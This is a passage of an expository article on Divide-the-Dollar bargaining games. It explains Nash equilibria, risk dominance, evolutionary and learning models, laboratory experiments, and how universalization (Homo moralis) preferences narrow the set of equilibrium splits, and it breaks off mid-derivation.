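# Divide-the-Dollar Games: How Moral and Fairness Preferences Change the Equilibrium Split

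## The game and its equilibria under self-interest

Divide-the-Dollar is a bargaining game in which two players each privately write down the share of a dollar they want. If the two demands total a dollar or less, both players get what they asked for. If they total more, both get nothing.

Economists use the game as a simple model of bargaining, in which two people both gain from a deal but want different deals. If the players care only about money, the theory allows any division of the dollar, so it gives no more reason to expect an equal split than to expect 99 cents for one player and 1 cent for the other. However, Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu (2024) point out in *Moral Preferences in Bargaining* that experiments tend to end in equal division when both sides are in the same position. One possible reason is that people care about fairness or morality as well as money.

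### The rules

Call the two demands x1 and x2, each a number between 0 and 1. The money that player 1 receives is his or her material payoff, which economists write as π(x1, x2):

π(x1, x2) = x1 if x1 + x2 ≤ 1

π(x1, x2) = 0 if x1 + x2 > 1

Player 2's material payoff follows the same rule with the demands swapped. The zero in the second line is the disagreement payoff, which each player receives if there is no deal. Demands of 60 and 40 cents use up the dollar exactly. Demands of 60 and 41 cents exceed it by one cent, so both players get nothing. Demands of 60 and 30 cents fit within the dollar, so each player gets what he or she demanded, and the remaining ten cents go to nobody.

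Divide-the-dollar is the simplest form of the demand game that the mathematician John Nash introduced in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations involving threats. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) describe the general form in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. There the players bargain over any set of possible results, and if their demands are incompatible, they get a status quo outcome, which need not be zero. One player's gain may reduce the other's payoff by more or less than that gain. When the players divide a dollar, each extra cent for one is a cent the other cannot have.

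In the abstract of a RAND paper, Nash (1950) describes two ways to develop a theory of bargaining. One starts from axioms, which are general properties that a reasonable solution ought to have. The other models the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game, in which the players cannot make enforceable agreements with each other. Divide-the-Dollar is a model of the second kind, in which each player makes one move and neither can talk to the other. Binmore and colleagues discuss the demand game under the heading of commitment because both players in effect make take-it-or-leave-it demands at the same time. Like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that real bargainers can often bind themselves this way, but they add that such commitments matter enormously wherever people can make them.

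### Best responses and equilibrium

A smaller version of the game makes the main ideas easier to see. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses one in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), a survey of how moral feelings might have evolved. Two players divide ten units of a resource, and each may demand only 3, 5 or 7. Each cell in the table shows what player 1 gets, then what player 2 gets.

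| | Player 2 demands 3 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the demand that gives them the most, given the other player's demand. If player 2 asks for 3, player 1's best response is 7. If player 2 asks for 5, it is 5, because asking for 7 would make the deal fail and asking for 3 would leave two units unclaimed. If player 2 asks for 7, player 1 can do no better than ask for 3.

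A Nash equilibrium is a pair of demands in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. John Harsanyi gives this definition in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. The equilibrium set in the table contains three pairs: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. In every other cell, at least one player could gain by changing their demand. At 3 and 5, for instance, two units are left over, and either player could gain by claiming them. At 7 and 7 both players get nothing, and either could gain by lowering their demand to 3.

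(Players could also leave their demands to chance. If each asks for 3 with probability 3/7 and for 7 with probability 4/7, neither can gain by doing anything else. Each then averages only 3 units, and about a third of the time both ask for 7 and get nothing. From here on, an equilibrium means a pair of definite demands.)

### Every exact split is an equilibrium

In the full game, each player may demand any share of the dollar. An exact split is a pair of demands that add up to one dollar. If both players care only about money, every exact split is an equilibrium, and there is only one other equilibrium.

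Suppose first that player 2 demands less than the whole dollar, so x2 < 1. Player 1 then receives whatever they demand, up to the remaining 1 − x2, but gets nothing if they demand more. Player 1's only best response is therefore to demand 1 − x2.

Suppose instead that player 2 demands the whole dollar, so x2 = 1. Player 1 then earns zero whatever they demand, because any positive demand breaks the limit and a demand of zero earns zero. Every demand from 0 to 1 is therefore a best response for player 1.

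In equilibrium, each player's demand is a best response to the other's. If x2 is below 1, player 1 must demand 1 − x2, which splits the dollar exactly, and by the same reasoning player 2's demand is a best response to player 1's. If x2 equals 1, it is a best response only if player 1 demands either nothing, which also splits the dollar exactly, or the whole dollar. The equilibria are therefore all pairs with x1 + x2 = 1, plus the pair in which both players demand 1.

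In the second kind of equilibrium, both players demand the whole dollar and get nothing. Yet neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because even a demand for one cent is too much when the other player demands the whole dollar. O'Connor's table has no equivalent, since the largest demand there is 7, which always leaves room for the other player to demand 3.

If the players must name whole cents, there are 101 exact splits, from 0:100 to 100:0, and so 102 equilibria. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* uses nearly the same game, with $100 in whole dollars, to show how multiple equilibria make the outcome hard to predict.

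Splits of 51:49 and 99:1 are both Nash equilibria, although 51:49 may seem more stable. In both cases, neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. At 51:49, the player who gets less asks for 49 cents. Asking for 50 would push the total to 101 and lose all 49 cents, while asking for 48 would give up a cent. At 99:1, the player who gets less asks for 1 cent and would lose it by asking for either 2 cents or nothing. The player who gets more cannot gain either, since asking for more would push the total over a dollar and asking for less would give up money.

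The splits differ in how much the poorer player loses by spoiling the deal, which is 49 cents at 51:49 and one cent at 99:1. A purely self-interested player will not give up even one cent, because he or she gains nothing from ruining the other player's 99 cents. A player with another motive might, even if that motive is weak.

### Money and utility

So far, each player has ranked outcomes by money alone. To include other motives, economists distinguish a player's material payoff from utility, which the player tries to maximize. The two are the same for a self-interested player. For other players, utility can also depend on what the other person gets or on how moral the demand seems. These motives change how players rank outcomes, and therefore their best responses, but not the rules or the money each pair of demands pays out.

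Utility can include a concern for fairness in several ways. A player with inequity aversion dislikes unequal material payoffs, out of envy when behind and guilt when ahead. A player with a fairness ideal regards a particular share as rightly theirs, and loses utility as their actual share moves away from it in either direction. A player with a universalization preference gives weight to the payoff they would get if the other player made the same demand. This counts against demanding 70 cents, because two such demands add up to more than a dollar.

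Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu also examine altruism, in which a player's utility is their own money plus some fraction of the other player's. Every exact split is still an equilibrium, because a player who lowers their demand from an exact split gives the other player nothing extra. If an altruist with the larger share of a 70:30 split asks for only 60 cents, the other player still receives the 30 cents they asked for, and ten cents are lost. Altruism does eliminate the equilibrium in which both players demand the whole dollar, because an altruist facing that demand would rather ask for nothing and let the other player have it all.

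### Removing equilibria and selecting among them

A preference can change how players divide the dollar by removing some exact splits from the equilibrium set, or by making one of them more likely while keeping them all in the set.

The ten-unit game can show both. Suppose a player who gets 3 while the other gets 7 resents this as much as losing a certain amount of money, and let that amount first be 4 units. The poorer player's utility at 7:3 is then 3 − 4 = −1. That player would do better by demanding 5, which would break the deal and leave both with zero. So 7:3 and, by the same reasoning, 3:7 are no longer equilibria, and the equal split is the only division left. But the resentment also creates a new equilibrium in which both players demand 7 and fail to agree, because a player who backs down to 3 would end up with −1 instead of zero.

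Now suppose resentment lowers the poorer player's utility at 7:3 by only 2 units. That player's utility is then 1, which still beats zero, so the equilibrium set is the same as for self-interested players. But the resentment may affect what happens. Consider a player who expects the other to demand 7 with probability p and 5 otherwise. Demanding 3 guarantees a deal, while demanding 5 produces one only if the other player also demands 5. A self-interested player compares 3 with 5(1 − p) and demands 3 once p is above 2/5. A resentful player compares 3 − 2p with 5(1 − p) and demands 3 only once p is above 2/3. A player who wants the larger share therefore has to be much more convincing to get it, even though 7:3 is still an equilibrium.

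The players' utilities and the rules determine which equilibria are removed, and anyone can check this by working out best responses. Explaining which of the remaining equilibria is selected also requires an account of what the players expect and how they came to expect it. Even a player who reasons perfectly, knows the rules, and knows that the other player wants only money cannot deduce whether to ask for 40 cents or 60.

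Jörgen Weibull, in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, describes two readings of equilibrium in Nash's doctoral thesis. In one, rational players who fully understand the game play it once. In the other, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, members of large populations play repeatedly and learn from experience which choices bring higher payoffs, without needing to understand the whole game. Under the second reading, the equilibrium people reach can depend on history. O'Connor reports, for example, that in evolutionary models the demand for half is more likely to spread than the unequal pair of demands, even though all three equilibria in the table remain. Nash also made a suggestion about how to choose among equilibria but did not pursue it. Abreu and Pearce (2015) gave it a formal basis in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*.

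The distinction affects what an experiment can show. Suppose pairs of players keep settling on 70:30. If their preferences are supposed to eliminate that split as an equilibrium, the result counts against the theory, or at least against the strength it assumes for those preferences. If the preferences only make 70:30 harder to reach, a few pairs who stay there are consistent with the theory, since a pair that has come to expect 70:30 has no reason to leave it. Testing the theory then requires comparing how often pairs reach each split with how often self-interested players would.

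## Self-interested players who still split equally

Self-interested players can have good reasons to divide the dollar equally. They may be unsure how much money there is, or each may ask for half because the other probably expects it. The rules may make a high demand costly, or people may have learned over time that asking for half pays best. An equal split alone therefore does not show that either player cares about fairness.

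### Uncertainty about the limit

In the basic game, the chance of a deal drops from certain to zero as soon as the demands exceed a dollar. In his 1953 article, Nash replaced this sudden drop with a gradual one. Let h be the chance that the demands fit, and suppose that h depends only on their total and falls smoothly as the total rises. A player who cares only about money wants to maximize the demand times the chance of getting it. For player 1, this is:

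x1 · h(x1 + x2)

Asking for a little more brings in more money if the deal succeeds, but makes success less likely. At player 1's best demand these two effects balance, so the derivative with respect to x1 is zero. If h′ is the slope of h, which is negative, then:

h + x1 · h′ = 0, so x1 = −h/h′

The same reasoning for player 2 gives x2 = −h/h′. Since h and h′ depend only on the total, they are the same for both players, so the two demands must be equal. (If h falls all the way to zero, there can still be an equilibrium in which both players demand the whole dollar and get nothing.)

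For example, suppose the chance of a deal follows the S-shaped curve h = 1/(1 + e^(T − 100)), where T is the players' total demand in cents. The chance is 50% when the demands total a dollar, 95% when they total 97 cents, and 98% when they total 96 cents. In equilibrium each player asks for about 48 cents, and the deal fails about 2% of the time. As the uncertainty shrinks, the curve gets steeper and both demands approach 50 cents.

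To see why unequal demands fail here, suppose the players ask for 66 and 30 cents. At this total, each extra cent that either player demands lowers the chance of a deal by about 1.8 percentage points. That added risk costs the player asking for 66 cents about 1.2 cents on average, which is more than the extra cent is worth, so that player does better by asking for slightly less. It costs the player asking for 30 cents only about half a cent, so that player does better by asking for slightly more.

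Eric Rasmusen builds a model on this difference in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020). Each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to break down. In the simplest example, a player's share is their fraction of the total toughness, and the chance of breakdown is the total divided by 12. If the players choose 4 and 2, the first would gain by being less tough and the second by being tougher. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 3, so they split the money equally but lose it half the time. In other versions of the model, the chance of breakdown is close to zero and the split is still equal.

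The players in these examples split equally because they are alike. In general, Nash's argument selects the division that maximizes the product of the two players' utilities. For players who care only about money and value each cent equally, the product is 50 × 50 = 2,500 at the equal split and 70 × 30 = 2,100 at 70:30. But if one player is more averse to risk, that player gets a smaller share, as Rasmusen also finds. Neither result requires anyone to value equality. Nash had derived the same solution from axioms. The project of finding games in which self-interested players reach the solution that axioms select is called the "Nash program," which Duman and Trockel trace to the introduction of the 1953 article.

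The argument depends on h being smooth. Suppose instead that the amount of money is equally likely to be anything from 95 cents to $1.05. Demands totaling up to 95 cents always fit, and each cent above that lowers the chance of a deal by ten percentage points. Demands of 65 and 30 cents are then an equilibrium. If the poorer player asks for 31 cents, the chance of a deal drops to 90%, so that player expects 27.9 cents instead of 30. The richer player loses even more by asking for 66. Neither gains by asking for less, because the deal is already certain.

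More generally, a player who raises a demand of x dollars by d dollars has an expected payoff of (x + d)(1 − 10d). For every positive d, this is less than x as long as x is at least 0.10. Any division of 95 cents that gives each player at least 10 cents is therefore an equilibrium, even 85 and 10. The uncertainty rules out only the most extreme splits because h has a sharp corner at 95 cents, where the added risk from asking for another cent jumps from zero to 10 percentage points. The formula x = −h/h′ does not apply at the corner because h has no single slope there.

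In theory, rounding off the corner restores the equal split, but only if players can adjust their demands by tiny amounts. With the S-shaped curve and demands in whole cents, any division of 96 cents that gives each player at least 33 is an equilibrium. At 60 and 36, for instance, the player demanding 36 averages 35.4 cents and would average 35.2 by demanding 37. To restore the equal split, the uncertainty must be large compared with the smallest possible change in a demand.

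Nash did not specify which curves are regular enough for the argument to work, and Abreu and Pearce later showed that it works for a large class of them. It is less clear how well the argument applies to laboratory experiments, where players usually know exactly how much money there is. The uncertainty would then have to come from another source. One possibility, which Rasmusen attributes to Carlsson (1991), is that players sometimes make mistakes when they announce their demands.

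### The safer and more obvious choice

Players may also be unsure what the other will ask for, even when they are certain about the money. Suppose they consider only the equal split and a 70:30 split in player 1's favor. Player 1 is sure to get 50 cents by asking for 50, so asking for 70 gives a higher expected amount only if the chance that player 2 asks for 30 is above 5/7, or about 71%. Player 2, as in the ten-unit game, should settle for 30 only if the chance that player 1 asks for 70 is above 40%.

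John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared two equilibria under this kind of doubt using a criterion they called risk dominance. For each equilibrium, they calculated what each player would lose by switching alone to his or her demand in the other equilibrium, and multiplied the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other, meaning that it is less risky to play. At the equal split, player 1 would lose 50 cents by asking for 70, and player 2 would lose 20 cents by asking for 30, which gives a product of 1,000. At 70:30, player 1 would lose 20 cents by asking for 50, and player 2 would lose 30 cents by asking for 50, which gives 600. The equal split therefore risk-dominates 70:30.

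The equal split also risk-dominates every other unequal exact split. If the larger share in the unequal split is a, the product of the two players' losses from deviating is (a − ½) × ½ at the equal split and (a − ½) × (1 − a) at the unequal one. The first product is larger because the smaller share, 1 − a, is less than ½.

Players may also settle on half without any calculation, just because it stands out. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, which each player picks because they expect the other to pick it. The equal split is the only exact split that treats both players the same, and Rasmusen notes that economists often assume a 50:50 outcome for this reason. To arrive at it, players must look for an outcome that is both symmetric and efficient, meaning that it leaves no money behind. Symmetry alone is not enough, because players also behave identically in the equilibrium where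 both choose at random between 30 and 70, and there the deal often fails.

Whether people look for such an outcome is a psychological question. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995) report that Schelling argued against the view that symmetry naturally stands out to people, and that Selten saw his theory with Harsanyi as an exercise in the logic of rational play rather than a basis for predicting behavior.

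A player who asks for half because it is a focal point may behave exactly like one who asks for half because it is fair, until expectations change. A self-interested player who learns that the other will ask for 70 cents will ask for 30, but someone who objects strongly enough to unequal splits might still ask for 50 and let the deal fail.

### Rules that favor lower demands

Several economists have changed the rules of the game so that self-interested players end up with an equal split. Brams and Taylor (1994) proposed a procedure that gives players another chance when their demands do not fit:

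1. Each player names a demand. If the demands fit within the dollar, both players get what they asked for.
2. If the demands do not fit, each player either keeps his or her own demand or takes over the other player's. They choose at the same time.
3. The usual rules apply to the new pair of demands, so if these do not fit either, both players get nothing.

Suppose player 1 asks for 70 cents and player 2 asks for 50. The total exceeds a dollar, so each player then either keeps their own demand or switches to the other's. If player 1 keeps the demand for 70, the deal fails whatever player 2 does. If player 1 switches to 50, the deal succeeds as long as player 2 stays at 50. Player 2 likewise gains nothing by switching to 70. If both players avoid choices that can only hurt them, each gets 50 cents.

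Under these rules, a player who asks for half can count on getting half. The other player either asks for half or less, in which case the demands fit at once, or asks for more and has to come down to half at the second step. Since both players can secure 50 cents, neither can get more than 50 in equilibrium. A 70:30 split is no longer stable because the player getting 30 can ask for 50 and get it. In the basic game, the same demand would have cost that player the 30 cents.

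Cetemen and Karagözoğlu (2014) use a different rule, which favors the player with the lower demand. If the demands total more than a dollar, the player who demanded less proposes how much each should give up to bring the total down to a dollar. If the demands are equal, the proposer is chosen at random. The other player can accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, both get nothing.

A self-interested proposer will ask the greedier player to give up the whole excess, and that player will accept because the remainder is better than nothing. The player with the lower demand therefore gets that amount in full. Suppose the players start by asking for 70 and 30 cents. The second player can ask for 69 instead, which is still the lower demand, and get all of it, leaving 31 for the first. The first player could then ask for 68 and get all of that. Each gains by asking for slightly less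 than the other until both ask for 50. At that point, a player who asks for more still gets only 50, and one who asks for less gets less.

Rasmusen describes another rule, from Anbarci (2001), that cuts both demands when they are too high but cuts the larger one more. These rules were all designed to remove the unequal equilibria of the basic game, so they cannot explain why people divide equally when they have only one chance. But many real negotiations continue after a first pair of incompatible demands. When they end in an equal division, the reason may be the procedure rather than the people's motives.

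### Learning and evolution

People may also ask for half because it has worked well for them or for people they imitate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this idea in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) with a model in which members of a large population meet at random and divide a cake. Each member always demands the same share, either a third, half or two thirds. Members who do well get more imitators or offspring, who make the same demand.

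Skyrms models this growth with an equation called the replicator dynamics. In its simplest form, each demand's share of the population changes from one generation to the next as follows:

next share = current share × (average payoff of that demand ÷ average payoff in the population)

A member who demands a third always gets it. One who demands half gets it unless the partner demands two thirds. One who demands two thirds gets it only from a partner who demands a third.

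Suppose the population starts with equal numbers making each demand. Those who demand a third and those who demand half each average a third of the cake, while those who demand two thirds average only two ninths. After one generation, the proportion who demand two thirds has fallen from 33% to 25%. This helps those who demand half, because they now meet fewer partners who demand too much for a deal. After another generation they are the largest group, at 43%, and eventually they take over the whole population.

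If only 10% start out demanding half, with 45% making each of the other demands, those who demand half average less than either of the other groups because they so often meet someone who demands two thirds. They die out, and the population settles with half its members demanding a third and half demanding two thirds. Everyone then averages a third of the cake, and a third of all the cake goes to waste.

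Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, proves that both these final states are stable. In the unequal population, a newcomer who demands half the cake succeeds only half the time and averages a quarter of the cake, while everyone else averages a third. Which final state the population reaches therefore depends on where it starts. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

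*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) estimates the size of these basins by simulating populations whose members divide ten dimes and may demand any whole number of them. It runs the simulation 100,000 times from random starting points.

| Demands in the final population | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27.5% |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8.8% |
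| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1.5% |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 0.04% |

When the money was divided into larger or smaller units, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division. The most common unequal result was always the one closest to an equal split. With a hundred pennies, for instance, some of the population demanded 49 and the rest 51.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, found much the same pattern in a finite population where chance affects who meets whom. They argue that this pattern explains equal division only in a weak, statistical sense, because a population that starts with a random mix of strategies has a substantial chance of ending up with unequal division.

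Skyrms gets a stronger result by replacing random meetings with ones in which people who make the same demand are somewhat more likely to meet each other. If a share p of the population makes a given demand, each of them meets someone with the same demand with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the strength of this tendency. With e = 0.2, people who demand half meet each other about a fifth of the time even when they are rare. In the mixed population that the other two demands would settle into, they average 0.35 of the cake, while everyone else averages 0.33. Their numbers therefore grow, and any population that includes some of them ends up dividing equally. D'Arms and colleagues reproduce this result too, but question whether people meet in this way.

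Similar people might meet more often if they live near one another. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated players on a square grid, where each divided ten dimes with up to eight neighbors and then copied the most successful person nearby. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The only exceptions started with fewer than 17 players who demanded half. When each player instead had new, randomly chosen partners every generation, equal division took over in only about 68% of runs. The higher rate on the grid was due mostly to stable neighborhoods rather than to copying the most successful person.

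The economist Peyton Young (1993) derived equal division from a different model, in which people learn from past deals. Members of two groups, such as landlords and tenants, meet in pairs to bargain. Each person knows a sample of the other group's recent demands and chooses the best response to it, but occasionally someone makes a random demand by mistake. Once in a while, enough random demands coincide to move the groups from one customary split to another.

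A simplified version with only two possible splits, 70:30 and 50:50, shows why this favors equality. If the custom is 70:30, the richer group does best to switch to demanding 50 once more than 29% of the poorer group's recent demands were for 50. If the custom is 50:50, a group does best to switch to demanding 30 only once more than 40% of the other group's recent demands were for 70. Leaving the equal custom takes more mistakes, so it lasts longer. Young proved for the full model that, as mistakes become rarer, two groups that are alike spend almost all their time at the equal split. If one group knows about more past deals, the long-run split favors that group.

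The drawback is that this can take a long time. Alexander and Skyrms consider a population of 10,000 in which two thirds demand four dimes and one third demand six. Demanding five pays better than demanding four only if fewer than 2,000 people demand six, so 1,334 of the 3,333 people demanding six would have to switch to five at the same time. If 1% of those 3,333 experimented in each generation, only about 33 would try a different demand.

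The philosopher Elliott Wagner points out that simple bargaining models also leave out how people came to have something to divide. If people must cooperate to produce what they divide, and could also earn something alone, unequal division can become unstable. In Skyrms's unequal population, everyone averages a third of the cake, so people who could earn 40% of a cake alone would stop cooperating. They would keep cooperating in a population that divides equally, because each would get half.

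The players in these models don't need to care about fairness, but real people might come to care about it through such a process. If asking for half pays well for long enough, people may begin to feel that they ought to do it and object when others don't. Alexander and Skyrms treat their work as a possible explanation of why people have norms of justice. Other models apply evolution directly to preferences. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* finds that inequity aversion can displace self-interest, and other researchers have made a similar case for universalization preferences.

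### Equal and unequal conventions in the laboratory

Van Huyck and colleagues studied how such conventions form in an experiment with 172 economics students at Texas A&M University. In each round, two students privately chose one of three ways to divide a dollar: 60 cents for themselves and 40 for the other, 50 each, or 40 for themselves and 60 for the other. If they chose the same division, they received those amounts; otherwise they usually got nothing. This rule is stricter than in Divide-the-Dollar, where demands of 40 and 50 cents would both succeed. The students could not communicate, and after each round the researchers randomly matched them with new, anonymous partners. Most sessions lasted 45 rounds, and a few ran longer.

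In each of two sessions, the researchers divided 14 students into seven "row" players and seven "column" players and always paired a row player with a column player. The labels did not affect what anyone could choose or earn. In the first five rounds, 79% of choices were for the equal split, and in the last five, all 70 pairs split equally.

Since most students chose the equal split from the beginning, they cannot have learned it during the experiment. Van Huyck and colleagues suggest that the students may have reasoned their way to it or brought the convention from everyday life. They also mention that some other researchers think people simply have a taste for fairness. All three explanations fit the result.

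In the other 12 sessions, the researchers made a single change. A student who asked for 60 cents now received 30 even if the two choices did not match. The payoffs to a student, in cents, were as follows:

| | Other asks for 60 | Other asks for 50 | Other asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student asks for 60** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Student asks for 50** | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| **Student asks for 40** | 40 | 0 | 0 |

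The equal split was still an equilibrium, but asking for 50 had become risky. Even if no one asked for 40, asking for 50 paid better than asking for 60 only if the chance that the other student also asked for 50 was above 60%. In the eight sessions with row and column players, only 21% of choices in the first five rounds were for the equal split. By the end, the equal split had disappeared from 11 of the 12 sessions.

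Four of these sessions had a single group of eight students with no labels. The students did not settle on an equal split, even though it was the only convention they could have formed, since they had no way to decide who should get the larger share. In the last five rounds, about three quarters of choices were for 60 cents and the rest were for 40. The students averaged 35 or 36 cents a round, when they could all have had 50.

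In five of the eight sessions with row and column players, the players settled into an unequal convention that gave column players 60 cents and row players 40. In one session, the two groups differed only modestly at first. Row players asked for 60 in 13 of their first 35 choices, and column players in 19. In the last five rounds, column players asked for 60 every time, and row players asked for 40 in 30 of their 35 choices. Over the whole session, column players averaged 50 cents a round and row players 36. Across the five sessions, column players earned 6 to 14 cents more per round than row players.

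The replicator dynamics predicted an unequal convention in all eight sessions, based on the students' first few choices. No convention had formed by the end of the remaining three sessions, and Van Huyck and colleagues do not consider the equation a satisfactory account of the students' behavior. Where the unequal convention did form, however, following it was in each player's interest. Once every column player was asking for 60, a row player could get 40 cents by accepting the smaller share, 30 by asking for 60, and nothing by asking for half.

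## Two players who ask what would happen if both demanded the same

If two players each ask for 60 cents, both get nothing. Knowing this might make someone reluctant to ask for 60 cents even when the other player is sure to ask for only 40, because the demand succeeds only if the other player doesn't make it too. A universalization preference builds this reluctance into a player's utility. If it is strong enough in both players, the equal split is the only equilibrium. If it is weaker, some unequal splits also remain equilibria, but not the ones closest to equality.

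### The universalization preference

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, give player 1 the following utility:

u(x1, x2) = (1 − κ) · π(x1, x2) + κ · π(x1, x1)

The first part is the money player 1 actually gets, given what player 2 demands. The second part is the money player 1 would get if player 2 made the same demand as player 1. The weight κ (kappa) is the player's degree of morality, which runs from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 the player cares only about money. At κ = 1 the player ignores the other player's demand and makes whichever demand would pay best if both made it.

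In Divide-the-Dollar, two identical demands fit within the dollar only if each is 50 cents or less. The hypothetical payoff is therefore 30 cents for demanding 30 cents, 50 cents for demanding 50, and zero for demanding anything more than 50.

Suppose both players have κ = 0.25 and split the dollar 70:30. The richer player's utility is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 0 = 52.5, a quarter less than the 70 cents received, because both players would get nothing if both demanded 70. The poorer player's utility is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 30 = 30, equal to the money received, because both would still get 30 cents if both demanded it.

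The idea resembles Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull describe the second part of the formula as an application of the imperative, and economists often call such preferences Kantian. But the resemblance is loose. Grillo (2026) points out in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* that these players judge an action by what would happen if everyone took it, which is closer to rule-consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those with the best results.

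Another objection, from the social theorist Jon Elster, is that this reasoning is magical thinking, because people act as if their own choice could determine what others do. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, answers that people do reason this way, and cites experiments in which they judged the morality of an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The formula also doesn't require any false belief. In the first part, the player takes the other's demand as given. In the second, the player judges a demand by what would happen if both made it, and can do so while knowing that the other will demand something else.

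A universalization preference differs from altruism and inequity aversion, which depend only on how much money each player ends up with. Suppose player 2 asks for 60 cents, and player 1 is choosing between 50 and 70. Either way the deal fails and both get nothing, so neither an altruist nor someone who dislikes inequality has a reason to prefer one demand to the other. But a player with κ = 0.25 gets a utility of 12.5 from asking for 50 and zero from asking for 70, because the deal would succeed if both players asked for 50 but fail if both asked for 70.

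### Why evolution might favor it

Alger and Weibull arrived at this formula by asking which preferences would survive evolution. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and each acts on preferences that the other cannot see. People who earn more have more offspring, or more imitators, who share their preferences.

The result depends on who meets whom. Let σ be the chance that a member of a very rare type meets someone of the same type. If people meet completely at random, σ is zero. If they interact with their siblings, σ is one half, because a sibling has an even chance of inheriting the same rare type. In Skyrms's model, where people who make the same demand tend to meet, σ is called e.

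Alger and Weibull give other examples in slides on the same work. If people learn business at school, and a fifth of them partner with a former schoolmate while the rest find partners at random, σ is 0.2. If young hunters learn their techniques at home and 30% of them then move to another community, σ is 0.7.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the argument works. Each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a version that Alger and Weibull use, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2.

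In a population of defectors, everyone earns 3. If a few cooperators appear and σ is one half, they meet a defector half the time and another cooperator half the time. They average ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5, so their numbers grow.

Now take a single person with κ = ½ who expects to meet a defector. Defecting has a utility of 3, because that is both the actual payoff and the hypothetical payoff if the other person did the same. Cooperating has a utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5, so this person cooperates. The calculation is the same as for a rare cooperator, except that it averages one person's actual and hypothetical payoffs instead of averaging over the people the cooperator meets.

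This holds in general. If everyone in the population takes action x, a rare newcomer who takes action z earns on average:

(1 − σ) · π(z, x) + σ · π(z, z)

This is the utility formula with σ in place of κ. People with κ = σ therefore already choose the action that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer who acts differently earns less. If a population behaves in any other way, some newcomers can do better. Alger and Weibull conclude that evolution favors a degree of morality equal to σ, and favors pure self-interest only if σ is zero or one person's payoff does not depend on what the other does. Alger and Weibull (2016) later extended the result to groups of any finite size.

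The theorem assumes that payoffs change gradually as people change their actions, but in Divide-the-Dollar, demanding one extra cent can reduce both payoffs to zero. At most, then, the theorem gives a reason to think that people acquire this preference in other parts of life and bring it to the game.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) raise a more serious objection in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*. They give a counterexample to the theorem as stated, but consider it minor because restricting the newcomers' preferences repairs the theorem. Their main point is that the theorem covers only populations in which everyone takes the same definite action. If people can randomize, or coordinate on taking different actions, newcomers can sometimes displace those with κ = σ.

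In one of their examples, two people each choose how much effort to make, and only the larger effort produces anything. Each person's payoff is four times the larger effort, minus the square of their own effort. With σ = ½, people with κ = ½ choose efforts at random between 1 and 2 and earn about 4.33 on average. Newcomers who flip a coin between efforts of 0.5 and 2.5 earn 4.75 on average. When two of these newcomers meet, half the time one works hard and the other mostly rests, which is the best arrangement in this game. People who imagine the other person always matching their own effort never consider that benefit.

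The objection matters for Divide-the-Dollar because the two players demand different amounts in every unequal split. Akdeniz and colleagues find that when people can coordinate on different actions, a population of ordinary altruists can resist invasion by people with other preferences, but a population with a universalization preference can't. If evolution made people altruists instead, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly a dollar would remain an equilibrium.

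Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that the argument explains why morality evolved in humans in particular. It works only if people meet their own type unusually often and cannot see each other's preferences. But humans are not unusual among species in how often they interact with relatives, and they behave morally toward strangers too. They are also unusually good at working out what others want.

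### Which splits survive

Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu worked out how this preference affects the game when two players have the same degree of morality. Their result takes only a few steps to derive.

For any κ above zero, the demands must add up to exactly a dollar in equilibrium. If they total less, at least one player is asking for less than half and could raise both the actual and the hypothetical payoff by asking for slightly more. If they total more, at least one player is asking for more than half and has a utility of zero. That player could get a utility of at least κ/2 by asking for 50 cents, even if the deal still failed. This rules out both players demanding the whole dollar, which is an equilibrium when they are self-interested.

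Next, take an unequal exact split in which the richer player gets a and the poorer player gets 1 − a.

The richer player's utility is (1 − κ)a, because the hypothetical payoff is zero. Asking for more breaks the deal and leaves nothing. Asking for less, but still more than half, gives up money without making the demand one that both could make. The only change worth considering is to ask for exactly half, which has a utility of ½. The richer player therefore stays if:

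(1 − κ)a ≥ ½, or a ≥ 1/(2(1 − κ))

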